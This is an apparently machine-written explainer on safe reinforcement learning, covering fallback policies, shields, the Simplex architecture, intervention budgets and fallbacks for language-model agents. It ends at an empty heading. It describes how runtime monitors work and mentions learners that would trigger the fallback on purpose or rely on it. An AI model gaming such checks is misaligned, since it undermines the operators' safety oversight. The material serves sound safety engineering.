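# Safe fallback policies and intervention-rate budgets for learned agents

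## Learned policies, fallback policies and the intervention rate

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to make a long series of decisions. The program acts, receives a score for what follows, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that scored well. The result is a learned policy, a trained rule that proposes an action in each situation. Learned policies can steer cars in simulators and keep simulated quadrotors in the air, but a high average score does not guarantee that every action is safe, and one bad action can wreck the car. Engineers therefore often pair the learned policy with a fallback policy (or backup policy), a conservative rule that brakes, lands or stands still, and add a switching rule that decides at each step which of the two acts.

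An intervention is a step at which the switching rule replaces or holds back the learned policy's action. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the number of steps, and an intervention budget is a stated limit or target for the number or rate of interventions. Interventions are a safety measure, but they also have drawbacks, which is why they are budgeted. Staying within the budget is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be safe.

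### The propose, test and execute loop

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a delivery drone on a city grid as its example. The drone's state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are to fly north, east, south or west. Wind sometimes pushes it into a different cell, so the same action does not always have the same result. With a fallback in place, each step of the flight goes like this:

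1. The learned policy reads the state and proposes an action, say north.
2. The switching rule tests that action in that state.
3. If north passes, the drone flies north. If it fails, the drone takes the fallback's action.
4. The drone's motion and the wind settle the next state, and the loop starts again.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the third move as a formula:

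$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the proposed action, *s* the state, φ the test and ψ the fallback. Their φ may stop a harmless action (a false alarm), but it never lets a dangerous one through (a missed danger). This guarantee requires a trustworthy model of the environment. Switching rules without such a model make both kinds of error.

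Control engineers call the whole arrangement a safety filter, and the older Simplex architecture has a similar structure. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to the design of the switching step, and that most filters use an all-or-nothing switch like the one above.

### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward, the number the learner receives after each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In one of the article's demonstrations, the drone receives a positive reward for reaching its target, a negative one for a collision, and a small negative one for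 every step.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Most methods weight later rewards less by multiplying the reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

Nothing so far treats safety as a separate requirement. A collision is only a bad score, and a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. The constrained version of the problem takes violations (events the safety requirement forbids) out of the reward and gives them their own account:

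$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The policy is π, the reward at step *t* is *r*, and the cost *c* is 1 at a step with a violation and 0 otherwise. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over many episodes. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected number of violations per episode at or below *d*. If *c* is 1 only on first entering an unsafe state, and the agent cannot leave that state, the total cost per episode is at most 1 and its average is the probability of failure. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use this to turn a limit on the probability of failure into a standard constrained problem.

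A budget that limits only expected violations guarantees nothing about individual runs, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. If a warehouse robot may bump into shelves an average of 0.1 times per episode, it can meet the limit by bumping once in every tenth episode or ten times in one episode out of a hundred. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same criticism about short bursts of unsafe driving. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, go further and require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be exactly zero. This seems excessive for a robot that bumps into shelves, but not for an aircraft.

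### A limit on violations is not a limit on interventions

An intervention budget has the same mathematical form as the violation limit, which is probably why readers confuse them. In the formula, *c* becomes an indicator that is 1 when the fallback acts, and *d* becomes the budget. But the budget limits how often the fallback acts, not the violations themselves. For this reason, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, count crashes separately from the steps at which an expert driving policy takes over from the learner.

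A system can stay within the violation limit and still exceed any intervention budget. A trivial example is a drone whose fallback keeps it on the ground at every step, which has no collisions but an intervention rate of 100%. In a less trivial example, Krasowski and colleagues trained five learning algorithms on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using several ways of correcting unsafe actions. Every corrected system had zero violations, but the intervention rates differed widely between methods.

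A low intervention rate can also accompany unsafe behavior, since switching the fallback off brings the rate to zero whatever the learned policy does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) gives an example on the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The learned policy was perfectly safe on the task it had trained for. Over a longer time horizon, it still performed well, but its probability of staying safe fell to essentially zero without the fallback, compared with 100% with it.

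The two limits can also be impossible to meet together, because tightening the intervention budget on a poor policy leads to more violations. Suppose a learned policy proposes a dangerous action on 5% of steps and the budget allows interventions on 1%. Even a switching rule that never raises a false alarm must let through dangerous actions on 4% of steps, unless the learned policy improves or the interventions steer it away from situations where it proposes them.

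### Why interventions cost something

The most obvious drawback of intervening is lower performance, as when a car brakes to stay safe and arrives late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* reports a lower reward with the fallback than without it on the original cart-pole task. The learned policy never failed on that task, so the interventions provided a guarantee but no measured improvement in safety.

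Tomashevskiy proves that if the probability of an intervention at each step is at most η, and each intervention changes that step's reward by at most Δ, the discounted return changes by at most ηΔ/(1 − γ). With η = 0.01, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is one unit. It counts only the reward changes at steps where the fallback acts, so it can understate the total loss. For example, a car that brakes may miss its gap in the traffic and lose time for the next minute, with no further intervention.

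Oh and colleagues argue that a safety filter need not cause any lasting loss of performance. They define a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. They prove that a policy trained and deployed with such a filter can, in the limit of training, match the best policy that never fails. In their robot simulations, a filter that checked each action by simulating the fallback's next moves had no violations, and the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered baselines. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, let some violations through. The theorem seems right to me, but it applies only to filters without false alarms, and it compares performance only with that of the best safe policy. In practice, then, false alarms cause much of the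 performance loss from a fallback.

Interventions also reduce what a learner experiences in training, since a learner that never reaches the edge of the road never finds out what happens there. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, using a shield, a switching rule computed from a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement. After 270,000 training episodes, each policy played 1,000 games with no shield. The agent trained without a shield outperformed every agent trained with one, and penalizing shielded agents 100 points for each blocked action during training did not close the gap in learning to avoid violations. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), however, argues that filtering improves sample efficiency, because the learner spends its time in the safe region where it will later operate. The two results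 are compatible if the filter stays on after training, since the Snake agents were tested with the shield removed.

A learner can also come to depend on the fallback's interventions. In the formal setting of Oh and colleagues, the reward follows the action that the filter executes, so a policy that proposes driving into a wall gets the same reward as one that proposes the correction itself. The reward therefore does nothing to correct the first policy. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit on interventions, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road and the expert took over almost constantly. Tested without the expert, it completed 0% of its routes, against 85% for the version trained with the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) likewise describes agents as relying too heavily on a shield that is suddenly removed, and proposes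 phasing it out gradually. If the fallback is permanent, dependence matters less for safety, but it still increases the number of interventions.

When the fallback is a human driver, or when a language-model agent holds a risky action for someone's approval, each intervention requires a person's attention. A controller that acts ten times a second and hands over 1% of its steps needs a person every ten seconds on average, which no one could keep up with for long. Peng and colleagues also ran a small trial with a human supervisor at a steering wheel. The learner reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, while a constrained method without a supervisor needed about 185,000. The supervisor drove for only a small part of those 15,000 steps but had to watch all of them, so the intervention count understates the labour. Interventions can also burden the person being overridden. In *Improving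 Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) study an AI system that overrides human chess players, and give cognitive load and lost autonomy as reasons to keep the overrides few.

### Four ways to state a budget

An intervention budget of "1%" or "two" means little unless we know how interventions are counted. Narayanan and colleagues use a per-step rate, requiring the expected fraction of steps with an override to stay below a set value. Multiplying that rate by the episode length gives an expected count per episode. A discounted count weights each intervention by the discount factor, so late ones add little to the total. A hard count limits the number of interventions in every episode, rather than on average.

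Take a policy with a 1% chance of an intervention at each step, in episodes of 200 steps, and assume for now that the steps are independent. The expected count is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The chance of getting through an episode with no intervention at all is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is 87%. The same behaviour looks quite different under each form of budget:

| Form of budget | What it limits | Result for this policy |
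|---|---|---|
| Rate per step | Average share of steps with an intervention | 1% |
| Expected count | Average number per episode | 2 |
| Discounted count, γ = 0.98 | Average number, with later ones weighted less | 0.49 |
| Hard count of two | Number in every single episode | Broken in 32% of episodes |

Published methods do not always use one form consistently. Peng and colleagues state their limit as a discounted count, but the controller that enforces it during training compares it with the undiscounted count per episode. In the example above, the two counts differ by a factor of four.

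A hard limit on the number of interventions, unlike a limit on the average, requires a rule for what happens when none are left. In the chess study, one version permits a single override per game, so the assistant must decide whether to use it now or wait for a worse mistake. A wrong guess is tolerable in chess, but a safety system should probably end the episode once its interventions run out, because otherwise the next dangerous action would go through.

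Interventions are also unlikely to be independent, because a fallback that takes over often keeps control for a while and dangerous situations come in clusters. If the fallback acts for 20 steps in a row in only one episode out of ten, the rate is still 1% and the expected count per episode is still 2, but the chance of any intervention in a given episode drops from 87% to 10%. A human operator would much prefer the clustered pattern, but a budget written as a rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

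Intervention may be measured in different units for methods that correct actions differently. For methods that replace an unsafe action or adjust it to the nearest safe one, Krasowski and colleagues count the share of steps at which the action changed, so a slight steering correction counts the same as an emergency stop. Other methods remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so there is no replacement to count, and Krasowski and colleagues instead measure how many actions remain. They report that lower intervention rates often went with higher rewards, but comparisons that include this second group of methods should be read with some caution.

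Confusing the per-step intervention rate with the probability of any intervention can make a nearly empty guarantee look useful. Wagener and colleagues prove that training with interventions reduces return by at most 2*P*/(1 − γ), plus the learning algorithm's own shortfall. *P* is the probability, averaged over horizons using the discount factor, that the best policy would ever trigger the switching rule. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If *P* is 1%, the guaranteed loss is at most 2. If the rule would instead override the best policy on 1% of *steps*, independently, *P* is about 50% and the bound is 99.5, almost the largest possible loss.

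## What a fallback policy has to guarantee

A fallback policy can prevent a violation only if it takes over in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the safety requirement because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The switching rule therefore has to keep the system in recoverable states, meaning states from which the fallback can still avoid all future violations. This is harder than avoiding violations one step at a time.

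### The braking example

Take a vehicle moving at 10 m/s towards a wall, with a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop, so its state is recoverable as long as the wall is at least 10 m away. But the switching rule acts only once per control step, here every 0.1 s, and in the worst case the learned policy spends that step accelerating at 3 m/s². The distance needed is then

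$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

where *v* is the speed, τ the length of the step, *a* the acceleration and *b* the braking rate. The vehicle covers 1.0 m during the step, reaches 10.3 m/s and needs another 10.6 m to stop, or about 11.6 m in total.

Suppose the wall is 11 m away. The vehicle is still recoverable, but if the rule allows one more step of acceleration, it will have 10.0 m left and need 10.6 m. It hits the wall at about 2.5 m/s with the brakes fully on. The rule therefore has to switch at 11.6 m, before the vehicle reaches the last recoverable state. The margin depends heavily on the assumptions:

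| Worst case the rule allows for | Distance at which it must switch |
|---|---|
| Braking starts at once | 10.0 m |
| 0.1 s of acceleration first | 11.6 m |
| The same, but the brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 14.3 m |
| 1 s of acceleration first, with good brakes | 28.4 m |

A larger margin protects against worse conditions but also triggers interventions when the learned policy would have braked in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method that shrinks the recoverable region according to how fast the state can change in one step, then switches to the fallback whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. This method is simple, but at 11 m it would override a learned policy that was already braking. Testing the proposed action instead of only the current state avoids that false alarm.

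To decide whether to switch, the system should simulate the proposed action for one step and then the *fallback*, and check whether that ends in a crash. Simulating the learned policy for a short time can detect the danger too late. With a half-second simulation, our accelerating vehicle would switch only 5.4 m from the wall, when it needs 10 m to stop. A longer simulation doesn't solve the problem in general. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that, for any simulation length, one can construct a system in which a violation becomes unavoidable before the simulation can detect it.

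Miller and colleagues call a set of states recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and the fallback's action never leads out of it. The learned policy may act only if its action also keeps the system in the set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays there whichever policy acts, and never reaches an unsafe state.

However, this rule can be much too cautious. In another of their examples, the learned policy moves back and forth between two states forever without any violation, but the fallback would cause one if it took over in the second state. Only the first state is recoverable, so the rule never lets the learned policy leave it, and the intervention rate is 100% for a safe policy. The rule would also stop a car from overtaking on a two-lane road if its fallback could only brake, because braking halfway through would leave the car in the oncoming lane. If the fallback could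 also complete the manoeuvre, the rule would permit overtaking when the road is clear. Improving the fallback can therefore lower the intervention rate without changing the learned policy.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how a short simulation can check that the fallback would keep the system safe from then on. The designer chooses a set of resting states that the fallback can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still in a safe place. The rule accepts an action if the simulated fallback then reaches a resting state without a violation. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it circles in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Because the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel, "indefinitely" here means long enough for a person to resolve the problem. A longer simulation lets the rule classify more states as recoverable, but the predictions become less accurate.

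### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, organises a control system around this idea. It has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified (the learned policy), a simpler, verified baseline controller (the fallback), and a decision module that chooses between them (the switching rule). The decision module tests whether the proposed command would keep the system recoverable.

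*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the decision module and the fallback in advance, but not the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues note that verification does not become harder as the learned policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the policy changes. This is convenient for machine learning, where the policy may change every week. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the learned policy.

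The guarantee depends on the operating system and the physical system as well as on correct code. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the fallback and the decision module must run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one removes the protection. The physical system must also behave as the designers assumed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system responds, and a fallback designed for the intact system may then fail. Even with correct software, if wear has reduced our vehicle's braking from 5 to 4 m/s² and the rule still switches at 11.6 m, the vehicle can hit the wall at about 4.6 m/s.

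A system of this type already flies on F-16 fighter jets, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path comes too close to the terrain. The manoeuvre is always to roll the wings level and pull up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than one computed afresh each time, and pilots trust it more because it matches their training.

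Some useful fallbacks are themselves too complex to verify in advance, for example a neural network that plans escape routes. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, handle this by checking each plan just before using it:

1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. The fallback produces a full plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere the system can safely remain, such as parked at the roadside.
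3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and executes its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command of the last safe plan it stored.

The system is then safe even if both controllers produce nonsense, as long as it starts with a safe plan, the decision module is correct and its model of the system is accurate. In simulation, two F-16s collided when neural networks steered their group without the checks, whereas a group of 15 kept 1,500 feet apart with them. Miller and colleagues classify this method as safe only if every safe state is also recoverable. That seems too harsh, because the proof already requires each accepted plan to stay safe permanently, so the method in effect checks recoverability at run time. But it needs a fast and accurate simulation, which is a demanding requirement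 outside well-understood physical systems.

### How much to ask of the fallback

Simplex requires the fallback to be safe from every state in which the switching rule might activate it, including states the fallback would never have reached by itself. A driver who never exceeds 50 km/h may not know how to handle a car that someone else has brought to 150. Every fallback is safe from its own recoverable states by definition, so the important questions are how many such states there are and whether the designers know which ones they are.

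A weaker requirement is that the fallback be safe from the *start* state, with high probability. SAILR, a method from Wagener and colleagues, requires only this. It compares the estimated risk of a proposed action with that of the fallback's action. The trained policy is then about as safe as the fallback, apart from a shortfall due to imperfect learning. If the fallback fails in 1% of episodes, the guarantee permits the trained policy to fail in at least 1% too. This requirement is much easier to meet, but safety then depends more on the switching rule, because the fallback may not help in states the agent reaches later. For example, a policy of staying parked is safe for a car that starts in a parking space, but it doesn't help once the car is on the motorway.

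A fallback can also guarantee success rather than safety. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, assume a fallback that reaches a goal from every start state with at least a chosen probability. In its basic form, the guarantee sets no deadline. They also state that their method does not detect or prevent constraint violations, so a delivery robot could knock over a pedestrian on the way to its goal and still satisfy the guarantee. Where such violations matter, a guarantee of reaching the goal can only supplement a safety guarantee.

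### A fallback for a computer system

Fallbacks can be useful even in systems that can't physically crash. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues simulate a load balancer, which distributes web requests among ten servers. For each request, the learned policy picks a server and decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another server. Duplicates save time when one server is slow and the others are idle, but they only lengthen the queues when all the servers are busy.

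The policy learns while the system is running, so it will sometimes make bad choices. If any server's queue reaches 100 requests, a fallback takes over and sends each new request to the server with the shortest queue, without duplicating it. The fallback keeps control until all the queues are empty. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of switch latched. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, which can make the system flip rapidly between the two policies. Early in training, the fallback performs better than the learner, so without a penalty the learner would learn to trigger it on purpose. Mao and colleagues therefore also penalise the learner for time spent under the fallback.

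During the experiment, the workload changed three times without warning, including a doubling of the request rate. Each change soon triggered the fallback, but the longest queue stayed below 300 requests. According to the main text, response times stayed under the 100-millisecond target, but according to an appendix, they only "rarely" exceeded it in early training. After the learned policy adapted, its response times were 9.8% and 11.5% better than those of the best fixed rule on the two workloads compared. Without the fallback, the queues grew without bound within the first 1% of the experiment.

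The threshold of 100 requests works like the extra distance in the braking example, because queues continued to grow after the switch. The guarantee has a similar physical limit. The fallback sends requests to the shortest queue, which drains the queues only if the servers together can process requests faster than they arrive.

Mao and colleagues think that many computer systems have a simple fallback of this kind, but that self-driving cars have no guaranteed-safe one. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop. Both are partly right, because pulling over is a good fallback on a road with a hard shoulder but a poor one in a narrow tunnel. Whether a fallback is safe depends on the situation, and this is an even bigger problem for software agents.

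### Do nothing, undo, stop or ask

Some software agents are language models that edit files, run commands and send messages on someone's behalf. The obvious fallbacks for such an agent are to skip the risky action, undo earlier steps, stop the whole task or ask a person. Each of these can be the wrong choice, even though they all seem harmless.

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's database to a new server. It blocks new orders, copies the data, directs the website to the new server, reopens the shop and finally deletes the old database. The best fallback changes from step to step:

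- **After copying, before the website moves.** Doing nothing keeps the shop closed, because the block on orders remains. Stopping is just as bad, and the program that would have removed the block is no longer running. Undoing works well here: the agent lifts the block and the shop carries on with the old database.
- **After the shop reopens.** New orders are now arriving in the new database, so restoring the old one would lose them. Undoing has become dangerous, whereas doing nothing is fine, since the only cost of keeping the old copy is some disk space.
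- **After the deletion.** If there is no backup, there is nothing left to restore. The last chance to intervene was just before the deletion, in the same way that the vehicle's last chance to brake was before the 10 m mark.

Escalating to a person is only as safe as waiting for the answer. Holding the deletion overnight does no harm, but holding the previous steps overnight means a night without orders. Delay is even more harmful when the proposed action is a safety measure. If a password has leaked and the agent proposes to revoke it, every minute of waiting gives the thief another minute of access. Escalation therefore needs its own fallback for when nobody answers. The agent should also check the situation again after approval. If a person approves the deletion of an empty folder at noon, a colleague may have put files in it by one o'clock.

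Aircraft engineers met similar problems with Auto GCAS, an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that the recovery manoeuvre must not start during aerial refuelling or landing, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If the navigation system is faulty, for example, the manoeuvre might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. They describe an interlock monitor that checks for conditions in which the fallback is available but unsafe to engage. In the database example, an interlock would prevent the agent from simply stopping while orders are blocked and require it to lift the block first.

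Designers can also make the simple fallbacks safe more often by changing the task. Many databases support transactions, groups of changes that take effect all together or not at all, so an agent that stops halfway through one leaves the data unchanged. Backups let people undo changes, and a delay before emails are sent gives someone time to cancel them. These measures create more resting states and reduce performance only a little.

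Unlike the vehicle, a software agent usually has no equation of motion. Nobody has an accurate model of every system its commands might affect, so designers can't compute the recoverable states and must approximate them, for example with a list of reversible actions. Such a list is useful but offers much weaker assurance than the proofs for Simplex. It is probably a mistake to use the same fallback in every situation, even "stop everything", which is especially tempting.

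### When no safe action exists

Every proof so far assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state and that the environment behaves as modeled, but either assumption may fail. If a pedestrian steps out 6 m in front of our vehicle, which needs 10 m to stop, the vehicle enters an unrecoverable state even if the learned policy and the switching rule have both worked correctly.

Mao and colleagues call a state doomed if every available action has some chance of leading to a bad state, either directly or through other doomed states. Read literally, the definition counts even a one-in-a-billion chance, so almost any car on a public road would be in a doomed state. Designers therefore have to accept a small probability of failure or assume a limit on how bad disturbances can be.

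A pass-or-fail test is useless in a doomed state because every action fails it, even though some actions are much better than others. If the vehicle brakes fully, it hits the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s instead of 10 m/s, with 40% of the energy. The fallback should therefore have a goal it can still pursue when safety is impossible, such as minimizing impact speed. For smaller disturbances, Hobbs and colleagues recommend surrounding the operating region with a buffer where the fallback steers the system back into the region.

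Two safety requirements can also conflict, as when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, and so may avoid the ground by crossing the airspace boundary. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both requirements, but it costs more and takes longer to build. Similarly, the load balancer for the overloaded servers would have to turn some requests away to keep the others moving.

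Revoking the leaked password may take the shop offline, leaving it active exposes customers' data, and asking a person gives the thief more time. The shop's owner has to decide in advance which harm is worse, because the agent cannot safely wait for an answer.

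## Shields computed from a model of the environment

In the braking example, a formula gave the last safe moment to switch. Most systems have no such formula, but if designers can describe the environment as a finite set of states, a program can find the recoverable states by searching. Shields are switching rules that rely on this search.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance, so the designers use a learned policy to save energy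 and a shield to ensure safety.

### How to build a shield

1. Designers write the safety requirement as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads one event at a time. The tank's automaton keeps track of how long the valve has been in its current position. It moves to an error state if the valve switches too early or the tank overflows or runs dry.
2. They build an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model with finitely many states. It has to include everything the real environment might do, but it can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. The tank's abstraction covers the water level and how fast it can change, but not the heater.
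3. A program combines the two into a game. The environment chooses how the water level changes and the controller chooses the valve position. The controller loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. The program solves the game backwards. It marks the error states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the controller does. The states still unmarked at the end are recoverable.
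5. In each recoverable state, the shield allows the actions that lead to another recoverable state for every possible move by the environment.

Near the top of the tank, the program searches backward from 100 litres, the level that breaks the requirement. If the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second, the level may reach 100, so the program marks that state. It then marks 96 litres with two seconds to go and 94 litres with three. The shield therefore never opens the valve above 93 litres. Near the bottom, the tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

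Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation as long as the abstraction is correct. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation, whatever the learned policy did next. The shield may still block safe actions if the real environment is milder than the abstraction's worst case. For example, if at least half a litre always flowed out each second, three seconds with the valve open would add at most 4.5 litres. Opening it at 95 litres would then be safe, but the shield would still block it. A more accurate abstraction can therefore lower the intervention rate without any change to the learned policy.

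A shield that interferes minimally in this sense can still intervene often. A learned policy that tries to open the valve every second at 95 litres will trigger the shield every second. Some later shields penalize each interference for this reason.

### Offering safe actions or overwriting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first, then replaces the action if it is unsafe. Both prevent the same violations, but they affect learning and the number of interventions differently.

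A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions from the learner's options before it chooses. The learning algorithm must therefore accept a list of forbidden actions, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several common algorithms have versions that do. Because the learner can choose only allowed actions, there are no overwritten actions to count. Designers could record which action the learner would have preferred without the list, but that preference would mean little because the learner has never tried the forbidden actions. Designers who have to meet an intervention budget therefore need a post-posed shield or a different measure.

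A post-posed shield works with any learner, including one that has finished training. The difficulty is what reward to give the action that the shield rejected. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

- The learner can treat the rejected action as if it had earned a punishment. It then learns to propose the action less often, without ever experiencing the violation, though nothing guarantees that it will stop.
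- The learner can credit the rejected action with the reward that the replacement earned. As with the policy that proposes driving into a wall, nothing then discourages unsafe proposals.

The shield has to stay on after training in both cases, but the second option also does nothing to control the intervention rate. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed. This keeps the learner's record accurate but gives the learner no direct incentive to stop proposing the rejected action.

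Punishing a learner for proposing unsafe actions can make it worse at its task, even though punishment looks like an obvious way to stay within an intervention budget. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot on a 15×9 grid had to visit two regions in order while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Some learners proposed one action per step. Others submitted a ranked list of three, from which the shield executed the first safe action, and these learners could also update their estimates for the rejected actions. Only the learner with three ranked actions and no punishments found the best route. On a smaller grid with bombs, however, a learner with three ranked actions *and* punishments reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. Ranked lists therefore seem to be a more dependable improvement than punishment.

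Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with a shield, provided that the rule for choosing replacement actions stays fixed and the learner can observe the shield's state. In the tank example, the second condition fails if the learner sees only the water level and not the time since the valve last moved. The shield will then sometimes replace "close" at 50 litres and sometimes not, and the learner cannot tell why.

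### Accepting a small risk

The shields described so far tolerate no risk at all, so if other aircraft sometimes behave erratically, they would never let a delivery drone take off. Probabilistic shields instead give each action a risk score:

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V_{\min}(s')$$

Here *P* is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *V*min(*s′*) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from *s′*. The score is the chance of a violation if the learned policy takes action *a* and then behaves as safely as possible. Designers often count only violations within a fixed number of steps, such as the number that fit within the drone's battery life, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk at each step makes a violation nearly certain.

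The shield then needs a threshold. An absolute threshold allows every action whose score is at or below a fixed number, while a relative threshold compares each score with the lowest one available in that state. Suppose three actions have violation probabilities of 0.01, 0.015 and 0.05. A rule that allows up to twice the lowest sets the limit at 0.02, so it permits the first two and blocks the third. An absolute threshold of 0.02 gives the same result here, but the two rules disagree in other states:

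| Risk scores of the three actions | Up to twice the lowest | At most 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.015, 0.05 | First two | First two |
| 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 | First only | All three |
| 0, 0.001, 0.01 | First only | All three |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | First two | None |

The relative rule is strict where the danger is negligible and lenient where it is serious, which seems backwards, but it always leaves at least one action available. With an absolute threshold, designers must decide what happens when every action fails the test. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) allows only the least risky action in that case.

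The third row is a serious problem for the relative rule, because doubling a risk of zero still gives zero. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) had this problem in every environment they tested in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes). Each environment had a policy with no risk, so the relative shield blocked every risky action, whatever factor they chose.

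Two sets of experiments compare absolute thresholds. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a demonstration in which a drone had to deliver a package without hitting a building, with a 5% chance at each move that the wind would push it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes in training. With a threshold of 0, the drone took a long detour around the building and earned a lower final reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and learned faster and earned more than with no shield.

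Pranger and Könighofer ran similar tests in MiniGridSafe, their extension of the MiniGrid library of grid worlds. In one environment, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside a pool of lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and with no shield, and averaged five runs of each. Both shielded agents reached a high reward early and had only a few violations, whereas the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. The thresholds in effect set a minimum distance from the lava. If each slip moves the agent one tile closer, two slips in a row have a probability of 0.01 and three have 0.001, so the stricter threshold adds roughly one tile to that distance.

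In a second environment, the agent had to reach the goal without being caught by an adversary that patrolled a fixed route. The shield was based on the adversary's worst-case moves and used a threshold of 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably and its reward stayed low.

These results are encouraging for small thresholds above zero, at least in small grid worlds. But both studies used preemptive shields, so neither measured an intervention rate. A designer therefore can't use the results to estimate how many interventions a threshold of 0.01 would avoid compared with 0.001.

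### Why a limit on each step does not limit the whole run

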